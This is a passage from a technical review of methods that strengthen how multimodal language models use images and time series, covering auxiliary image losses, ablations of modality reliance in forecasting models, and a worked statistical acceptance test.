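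They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on photographs with phrases that each describe one object, then checked how well the angles outlined the object. The overlap with the true mask was 66.8% after training with the text loss alone and 73.4% with the angular loss added. When a segmentation model drew the masks instead of people, the overlap was 69.6%. The improvement also extended to kinds of objects absent from the training data.

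The overlap score measures the same angles that the loss trains, so a large gain is expected. Accuracy improved less, from 80.6% with text-only fine-tuning to 81.2% on VQA v2, and from 87.5% to 89.9% on POPE. The model doesn't use the image tokens' last-layer outputs when it answers, so these gains must come from changes that the loss caused in earlier layers.

### Adding image patches to the vocabulary

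Developers can also extend next-token prediction to images. A separate tokenizer assigns each part of a picture one of a fixed set of codes, and the codes join the words in the model's vocabulary. The model then predicts the codes as well as the text:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}=-\sum_j\log P(c_j\mid\text{everything before } j),$$

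where $c_j$ is the code at image position $j$. The codes serve only as targets. The model still receives detailed features from its vision encoder, so rounding each patch to a code does not remove detail from the input.

*Youtu-VL* (2026) and *VIVAS* (Kan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) use a vocabulary of 150,000 codes built from the features of two frozen encoders. DINOv3 supplies features that capture the picture's layout, and SigLIP 2 supplies features tied to language. *UVU* (Kan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds its vocabulary from pixels. It groups 2 billion patches of 32 by 32 pixels into 200,000 clusters and uses the average patch of each cluster as its code. Plain backgrounds dominate the patches, so UVU samples the common codes less often during training.

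All three methods apply the image loss during pretraining on images and text. Kan and colleagues report that a separate denoising network, like the one in ROSS, made training unstable at this stage, while predicting codes did not. Their results for models with and without the image loss include:

| Test | VIVAS, without | VIVAS, with | UVU, without | UVU, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a described object (RefCOCO) | 88.1% | 93.6% | 85.6% | 91.8% |
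| Counting and spatial questions (CV-Bench 2D) | 74.2% | 80.4% | 68.4% | 73.0% |
| Depth and distance (CV-Bench 3D) | 87.7% | 93.0% | 67.8% | 76.6% |
| Paired questions (HallusionBench) | 57.3% | 59.1% | 59.2% | 66.6% |
| General questions (MMStar) | 70.4% | 71.1% | 52.9% | 55.0% |

VIVAS improved on all 39 benchmarks in its main comparison, with the largest gains on tests of location, counting and depth. But accuracy stayed low when pictures contradicted expectations. It rose from 18.3% to 22.2% on the altered animals, logos and other pictures that Vo and colleagues created.

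*Youtu-VL* shows an advantage throughout pretraining on an average of 27 benchmarks, but this is not independent of the evidence from VIVAS. The tokenizer, the 2.4 trillion tokens of multimodal training and the scaling figures match, so the two papers appear to describe much the same training. *Youtu-VL* also adds labels for objects and depth. It scores each vocabulary entry separately as present or absent, so one patch can have several labels, which the word labels in DV-SFT do not allow.

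### Targets tied to language or independent of it

Kan and colleagues compared targets for VIVAS in shorter training runs of 0.5 trillion tokens. Averaged over 12 benchmarks, the results were:

| Image target | Average accuracy | Benchmarks improved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | – |
| Codes learned by reconstructing pixels | 51.0% | 0 of 12 |
| Codes from SigLIP 2 | 52.9% | 9 of 12 |
| Codes from DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 | 55.5% | 12 of 12 |

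They conclude that targets independent of language are too far from text to help, while targets from SigLIP 2 mostly repeat what the model's own SigLIP 2 encoder provides. The table supports the second point better than the first. The only language-independent codes they tested came from reconstructing pixels. They group DINOv3 with these codes in principle but did not test it alone, so the codes may have done poorly because of their focus on pixels rather than their independence from language.

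Other results also suggest that a target need not be tied to language. The best overall target in VIRAL was DINOv2, which learned without text. It beat CLIP, which learned by matching images with text. UVU's clusters come directly from pixels, yet they improved all three benchmarks. In the same comparison, codes from a tokenizer that reconstructs pixels lowered scores by about six points. That comparison was uneven, because the model with the tokenizer's codes also seems to have received its input through the tokenizer, which discards detail.

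UVU attributes the difference to a conflict between the image and text losses. The angle between their gradients was 90 degrees or more throughout training with the tokenizer's codes, but stayed below 90 with UVU. When the angle is above 90 degrees, a small step to reduce one loss increases the other. At exactly 90 degrees, the step leaves the other loss unchanged, so the gradients don't conflict, although the paper treats this case as a problem.

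Another test shows that it matters whether features serve as a target or an input. Kan and colleagues gave a model DINOv3 features alongside its usual SigLIP 2 input but used no image loss. It scored 50.7% on CV-Bench, no better than the ordinary model's 51.0% and well below the 56.3% for VIVAS. The best targets so far describe objects and their layout more clearly than the model's own encoder does. Whether the link to language also helps is still unclear, and a run with DINOv3 codes alone would test this.

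### Why the image loss stops before the last stage

VIVAS and UVU both turn the image loss off for the final training on instructions. UVU's stated reason is more precise understanding of instructions, but the paper does not compare the alternatives. Kan and colleagues did compare them for VIVAS, on four benchmarks:

| Image loss in pretraining | Image loss in the last stage | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
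| No | No | 58.3% |
| Yes | No | 60.2% |
| No | Yes | 58.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 58.8% |

Leaving the loss on during the last stage removed about three quarters of the gain from pretraining, even though that stage used only 4.2 billion tokens. Kan and colleagues attribute this to the loss interfering with instruction following, which is plausible because a model that has to predict patches at its output has less freedom to prepare the answer there. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues moved their loss to the last layer, some scores fell below those of the ordinary model.

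But none of the four benchmarks measures instruction following separately, and the image loss weight may have been too high. VIVAS uses 0.5, while DV-SFT needed 0.002. A picture also has many more tokens than a short answer, so a summed image loss can easily outweigh the text loss during fine-tuning. Image supervision does not always conflict with this stage, since VIRAL, predictive regularisation, DV-SFT and the angular loss all improved models during training on instructions or specific tasks. Repeating the last stage of VIVAS with several smaller weights, and scoring format errors separately from visual mistakes, would help find the cause.

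### Versions for time series

These papers tested only images, so their gains may not carry over to time series. Predictive regularisation would be the easiest to adapt, because any model with a series encoder already has the initial tokens that serve as targets. VIRAL would need a pretrained time-series model whose patches line up with the encoder's. If that model normalises its input, its features would contain the shape of the series but not its level.

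Time series could be easier to label than photographs. A program that generates synthetic series can record where it places each spike and change point, then use those positions to label the patches automatically. In the earlier series with a spike of 41, the patch containing 41 would be labeled "spike". For real series, a formula could supply some of the labels, but its definition of a spike would shape what the model learns.

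Unified prediction needs no new vocabulary when the model reads a time series as text, because the digits are already text tokens that developers can include in the loss. If the model uses an encoder, developers could group patches of values into codes, as UVU does with pixels, but two series with slightly different values might then get the same code. Predicting the next patch is also a form of forecasting, so if the series is mostly noise, much of the loss will come from values that no model can predict.

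### Choosing a method

The choice depends on where the information is lost. If probes find the right answer at the answer position and the model still gives the usual one, none of these losses addresses the fault directly. Training on pairs of similar images with different answers is a better first step. For other faults, the methods fit as follows:

| Method | Extra labels | Extra computing | When it fits |
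|---|---|---|---|
| VIRAL | None | A second vision encoder during training | Detail fades in the middle layers, and another encoder represents it more clearly |
| Predictive regularisation | None | A small network during training | Detail fades in the middle layers, and the budget is small |
| DV-SFT | Printed words and their positions, found by software | Labelling before training | The encoder captures text in pictures, but the model misreads it |
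| Angular loss | Object masks, from people or a segmentation model | Making the masks | The model confuses which object is where |
| Unified prediction | None for the basic image loss | An image vocabulary and pretraining on a trillion tokens or more; answers take 3.8% longer in VIVAS | A developer is pretraining a new model that must locate, count or judge depth |

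## Establishing what an improvement came from

A model can score higher after a remedy without using its images or time series any more than before. The extra training may only have taught it the answer format or the usual answers in a new dataset. To find out what caused a gain, a developer has to compare models that differ in only one respect. Some published gains look different under such a comparison.

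### Reliance and contribution

Removing a modality from a trained model's input measures how much that model relies on it. Retraining the model without the modality measures what the modality contributes. Let $s(M,T)$ be the score of a model trained on modalities $M$ and tested on $T$. For modality $x$,

$$\text{reliance}=s(\text{all},\text{all})-s(\text{all},\text{all}\setminus x),$$
$$\text{contribution}=s(\text{all},\text{all})-s(\text{all}\setminus x,\text{all}\setminus x).$$

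Suppose every X-ray in a dataset comes with a report that describes it completely. A model might learn to read only the X-rays and fail when they are missing, so it would rely on them heavily. But if a model trained on the reports alone does equally well, the X-rays add nothing beyond what the reports provide.

*MMTA* reports both measurements for TimeOmni-v, a version of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with a series encoder. Scores run from 0 to 1 and weight every answer category equally. Averaged over six classification tasks, removing images or video at test time lowered the score from 0.601 to 0.349, and removing the series lowered it to 0.406. Reliance on each input varied greatly between tasks. In recognizing human actions, the score fell from 0.343 to 0.006 without video but only to 0.327 without the motion sensors. In detecting missing parts on an assembly line, removing the series lowered the score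 from 0.362 to 0.049, though that test has only 46 examples.

On a task about whether someone carried out a procedure correctly, removing either the video or the time series lowered the score by only about 0.04. The video and the time series may each have made up for the loss of the other, or the model may have relied on the written list of actions in the prompt. Removing both at once would help distinguish these explanations.

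The retraining experiments covered six of the nine datasets. On hospital questions about death and discharge, a model retrained without the patients' vital signs did no worse. Removing the vital signs only at test time did not lower the score either, which was 0.602 with them and 0.615 without. *MMTA* concludes that the X-rays and radiology reports carry more of the relevant information. But a model that had never learned to read vital signs would produce the same two results. The test is also imprecise because it has only 150 cases. On these cases, the 95% interval for the difference between TimeOmni-v and another model was 0.21 wide.

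How much a modality contributes also depends on the model and its training. On a task about robot errors, every version of TimeOmni-v retrained with fewer modalities did worse than the full model. Yet a linear classifier using only the encoded time series, or only the encoded video, beat the full model by about 8%. The task therefore did not require more than one modality, even though TimeOmni-v benefited from having several.

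### Encoded data against the same data as text

TimeOmni-v scored 0.844 on the robot task, compared with 0.126 for Gemini-3-flash, the best of the general models. The researchers fine-tuned TimeOmni-v on the task but did not fine-tune the general models, so this comparison does not show that the encoder caused the improvement.

They therefore also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with the series written as text, using the same training budget. This version was only 0.4% behind TimeOmni-v on the hospital questions and 11% ahead on questions about why a car braked. Some of the braking labels depend on whether the car in front slowed for at least two consecutive video frames, a detail that the encoder's patches of 16 values can blur.

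In forecasting, the text version had 8% to 55% more error than TimeOmni-v, but it also wrote its forecasts as digits while TimeOmni-v used a separate output layer, so the encoder may not explain the whole difference. The encoder's clearest benefit was in handling long series, since a typical robot series took 167,041 tokens as text and 722 when encoded.

Xu, Pillai and colleagues (2025), in *LENS*, made a similar comparison for a model that describes symptoms of depression and anxiety from four hours of phone and smartwatch data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B with a series encoder and again with the sensor readings as text. A judge model scored how well each summary matched the symptoms that the person had reported:

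| Measure | Encoder | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Presence and severity of symptoms, summaries | 0.601 | 0.583 |
| Word overlap with the reference, summaries | 0.410 | 0.390 |
| Word overlap with the reference, single questions | 0.603 | 0.172 |

The encoder version had at most a small lead in mentioning the right symptoms in its summaries. The text version scored 0.789, while the paper gives both 0.753 and 0.801 for the encoder version. The large gap on single questions is in the wording of the answers. Xu and colleagues attribute this gap to the difficulty of reasoning over long lists of numbers, but the text version may not have learned the expected phrasing. Its symptom score on these questions would help settle this, but they don't report one. The encoder version also had an earlier training stage on general questions about time series, so the encoder may not be the only difference.

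A swap test gives better evidence that the model used the sensors. When Xu and colleagues gave the model another participant's sensor readings, its symptom score fell from 0.601 to 0.480, while word overlap hardly changed (0.410 to 0.408). A remedy judged by word overlap could therefore appear to work without making the model use the readings more.

Much of the symptom score remained after the swap, probably because the participants had a lot in common. All had a diagnosis of major depression, and they reported at least some fatigue in 89% of their responses. Scoring one fixed description of a typical participant would show how much of the 0.480 can be achieved without sensor data.

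### When the neglected input is text

Some forecasting models predict the future values of a series from its past values and written reports. In *Semantics or Structure?*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested three such models, TaTS, MM-TSFlib and Aurora, on Time-MMD, a benchmark that pairs time series from nine domains with reports. They replaced the reports with empty text, a constant sentence, reports from other dates, reports from another domain, or a sentence listing the true future values. None of these replacements changed the average squared error by more than 0.16%.

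TaTS and MM-TSFlib were retrained on each kind of replacement text, so their results measure what the reports' content contributes. Aurora was tested with the replacement text but not retrained, so its results measure how much the trained model relies on the reports' content.

Earlier work had credited the reports with an improvement because turning off the text branch made forecasts worse. Sridhar and colleagues reproduced this, with 7.6% more error for TaTS and 1.9% more for MM-TSFlib. But the same switch also removed a column of numbers that comes with the dataset. A language model had produced these numbers by forecasting each series from its own past. TaTS combines the column $p$ with the output $f$ of its forecasting network:

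$$\hat y=(1-w)f+wp,\qquad w=0.5.$$

Half of the TaTS forecast is therefore the column itself. In MM-TSFlib, where the column has a weight of 0.1, setting it to zero but keeping the text raised the error by 1.5%, close to the 1.9% from removing both. The same change raised the error of TaTS by 20%, but this overstates the column's value because replacing half the forecast with zeros also shrinks the forecast. A cleaner test would keep the text, remove the column and give the network its full weight.

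The averages would also hardly show a benefit in eight of the nine domains, because the ninth, Security, accounts for about 95% of the averaged error. In MM-TSFlib, replacing the text changed the error in individual domains by up to 13%, raising it in some and lowering it in others. For Aurora, turning off the text branch left the error exactly the same in every domain, although empty text changed it slightly, so the switch may not have worked. A faulty switch would not affect the results with replacement text.

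### Text encoders with their own target

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Text Actually Help?*, studied the text branches of TaTS and MM-TSFlib and concluded that their outputs hardly depended on what the reports said. They call this text collapse. Their main measure is effective rank, which is 1 when a branch's outputs vary along a single direction and higher when they vary along many. If $p_i$ is the share of the $i$th singular value in the matrix of outputs, after subtracting their average, the effective rank is

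$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\right).$$

The rank of the text branch's outputs was very low for both models with all six forecasting networks tested. But a low rank does not prove that a branch ignores its text. A branch that reduced each report to one number, such as how much demand should rise, would have a rank of 1 and could be very useful. Rank also does not depend on the size of the variation, so outputs that differ only by tiny random amounts could have a high rank.

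Removing the text is a more direct test. When Nguyen and colleagues did this for TaTS with PatchTST, a common forecasting network, the forecasts did not change at all in most domains. This is probably because PatchTST normally forecasts each channel separately, so text supplied as extra channels cannot affect the target's forecast. If so, the model could not have learned from the text, and better training examples would not help.

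The REST-TS paper attributes text collapse to the close relationship between a series' past and its future, which leaves little for the text to explain. Its method trains the text branch to predict the part of the future that a forecast from the series alone misses. A slowly updated copy of the forecasting network makes this forecast, and the method subtracts it from the true values. It then splits the remainder into a smooth trend, high-frequency noise and sudden events. The text branch has to predict the trend and the events, and each of these two losses has a weight of 0.1.

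REST-TS had lower error than both earlier methods in most of the 36 combinations of network and domain in the main comparison. Removing the text also changed REST-TS's forecasts more than those of the earlier methods, which shows that the text affects the forecasts but not that its content improves them. Removing both the split and the slowly updated copy raised the average error by only 0.9% to 1.4%. Retraining REST-TS on shuffled reports, as Sridhar and colleagues did with the other models, would show how much of its advantage comes from the reports' content.

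It is also uncertain how much useful information the reports contain. Nguyen and colleagues rule out poor data because experts curated the reports. Sridhar and colleagues found that consecutive reports have an average cosine similarity of 0.99 when encoded with GPT-2, the text encoder in TaTS. But even shuffled reports score 0.96, so the encoder probably obscures many of the differences between reports.

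### The role of the training target

These forecasting models output numbers and under-use their text input, so text has no automatic advantage, even though most vision-language models output text and under-use images. A model tends to rely on the input that most easily predicts its training target, which for a forecast is usually the series' own past.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the target, because the forecasting models also use frozen text encoders and do not produce their output with a large pretrained language model. Models trained on a numerical target also do not always neglect the text. In *MMTA*'s three forecasting tasks, every version of TimeOmni-v retrained without some of the text or images had 20% to 81% more error. A cleaner experiment would train the same model twice on the same series and reports, once to give the forecast as a number and once to describe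 it in words, and then swap each input in turn.

The modality a developer needs to protect therefore depends on the task. Training a small model on each input alone shows which input predicts the target most easily. REST-TS also suggests an auxiliary loss that rewards the neglected branch for predicting the part of the answer that the dominant input gets wrong, instead of rewarding the model for keeping the whole signal, as a reconstruction loss does.

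### An acceptance test

Suppose a developer adds a reconstruction loss to a time-series model and trains it on new examples. The test set has 400 matched pairs of series, and a pair counts only if both answers are right. All the numbers here are invented:

| Model | Pairs right | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 | 30% |
| Control: new examples, no new loss | 165 | 41% |
| Remedied: new examples and new loss | 180 | 45% |

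The remedied model gained 60 pairs, and the control, trained without the loss, gained 45 of them. The loss therefore accounts for the other 15, a quarter of the gain.

Those 15 pairs could still be due to chance. Suppose the remedied model gets 40 pairs right that the control gets wrong, and the control gets 25 right that the remedied model gets wrong. McNemar's test uses only these 65 pairs:

$$\chi^2=\frac{(40-25)^2}{40+25}=3.46,\qquad p\approx0.06.$$

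An exact version of the test gives a $p$-value of about 0.08. The estimated benefit of the loss is 3.75 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 7.7. The developer has good reason to keep the new examples but not yet enough evidence to keep the loss. If the true effect is this size, a test would need about 900 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level.

The $p$-value accounts only for variation from the choice of questions. Training with a different random seed could also change the result, so the developer should train both the control and the remedied model several times. Another control could use the same loss but make the model reconstruct the series belonging to a different example. If that model improved equally, the benefit would not come from preserving the right series.

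### Side effects to measure

A remedy can improve the pair score and still make the model worse to use, for example by making it refuse valid inputs. One model trained with TIDE refused 44% of valid images. The developer should set a limit on such refusals before training and count them on valid inputs, including noisy ones. A small test cannot establish that refusals are rare, because a model that refuses none of 100 valid questions could still have a true refusal rate as high as 3%.

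Training can also damage the model's language ability. Xu and colleagues updated every parameter of their language model, while *MMTA* trained a small set of added parameters, but neither tested the trained model on ordinary language tasks. The developer should give the original, control and remedied models the same text-only questions, covering general knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. If the control's scores fall as much as the remedied model's, the likely cause is the new examples or the fine-tuning itself rather than the added loss term.

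The improvement may also fail to carry over to new domains. *MMTA* trained TimeOmni-v separately on each dataset, so its results do not show whether training on one kind of series helps with another. Xu and colleagues tested on 40 people absent from the training data, but these people had the same diagnosis and wore the same model of watch as those in the training data. A stricter test would keep an entire hospital or type of sensor out of training and build matched pairs from its data. If the remedied model beats the control only on familiar sensors, the developer should limit its use to those sensors or collect more varied training data.
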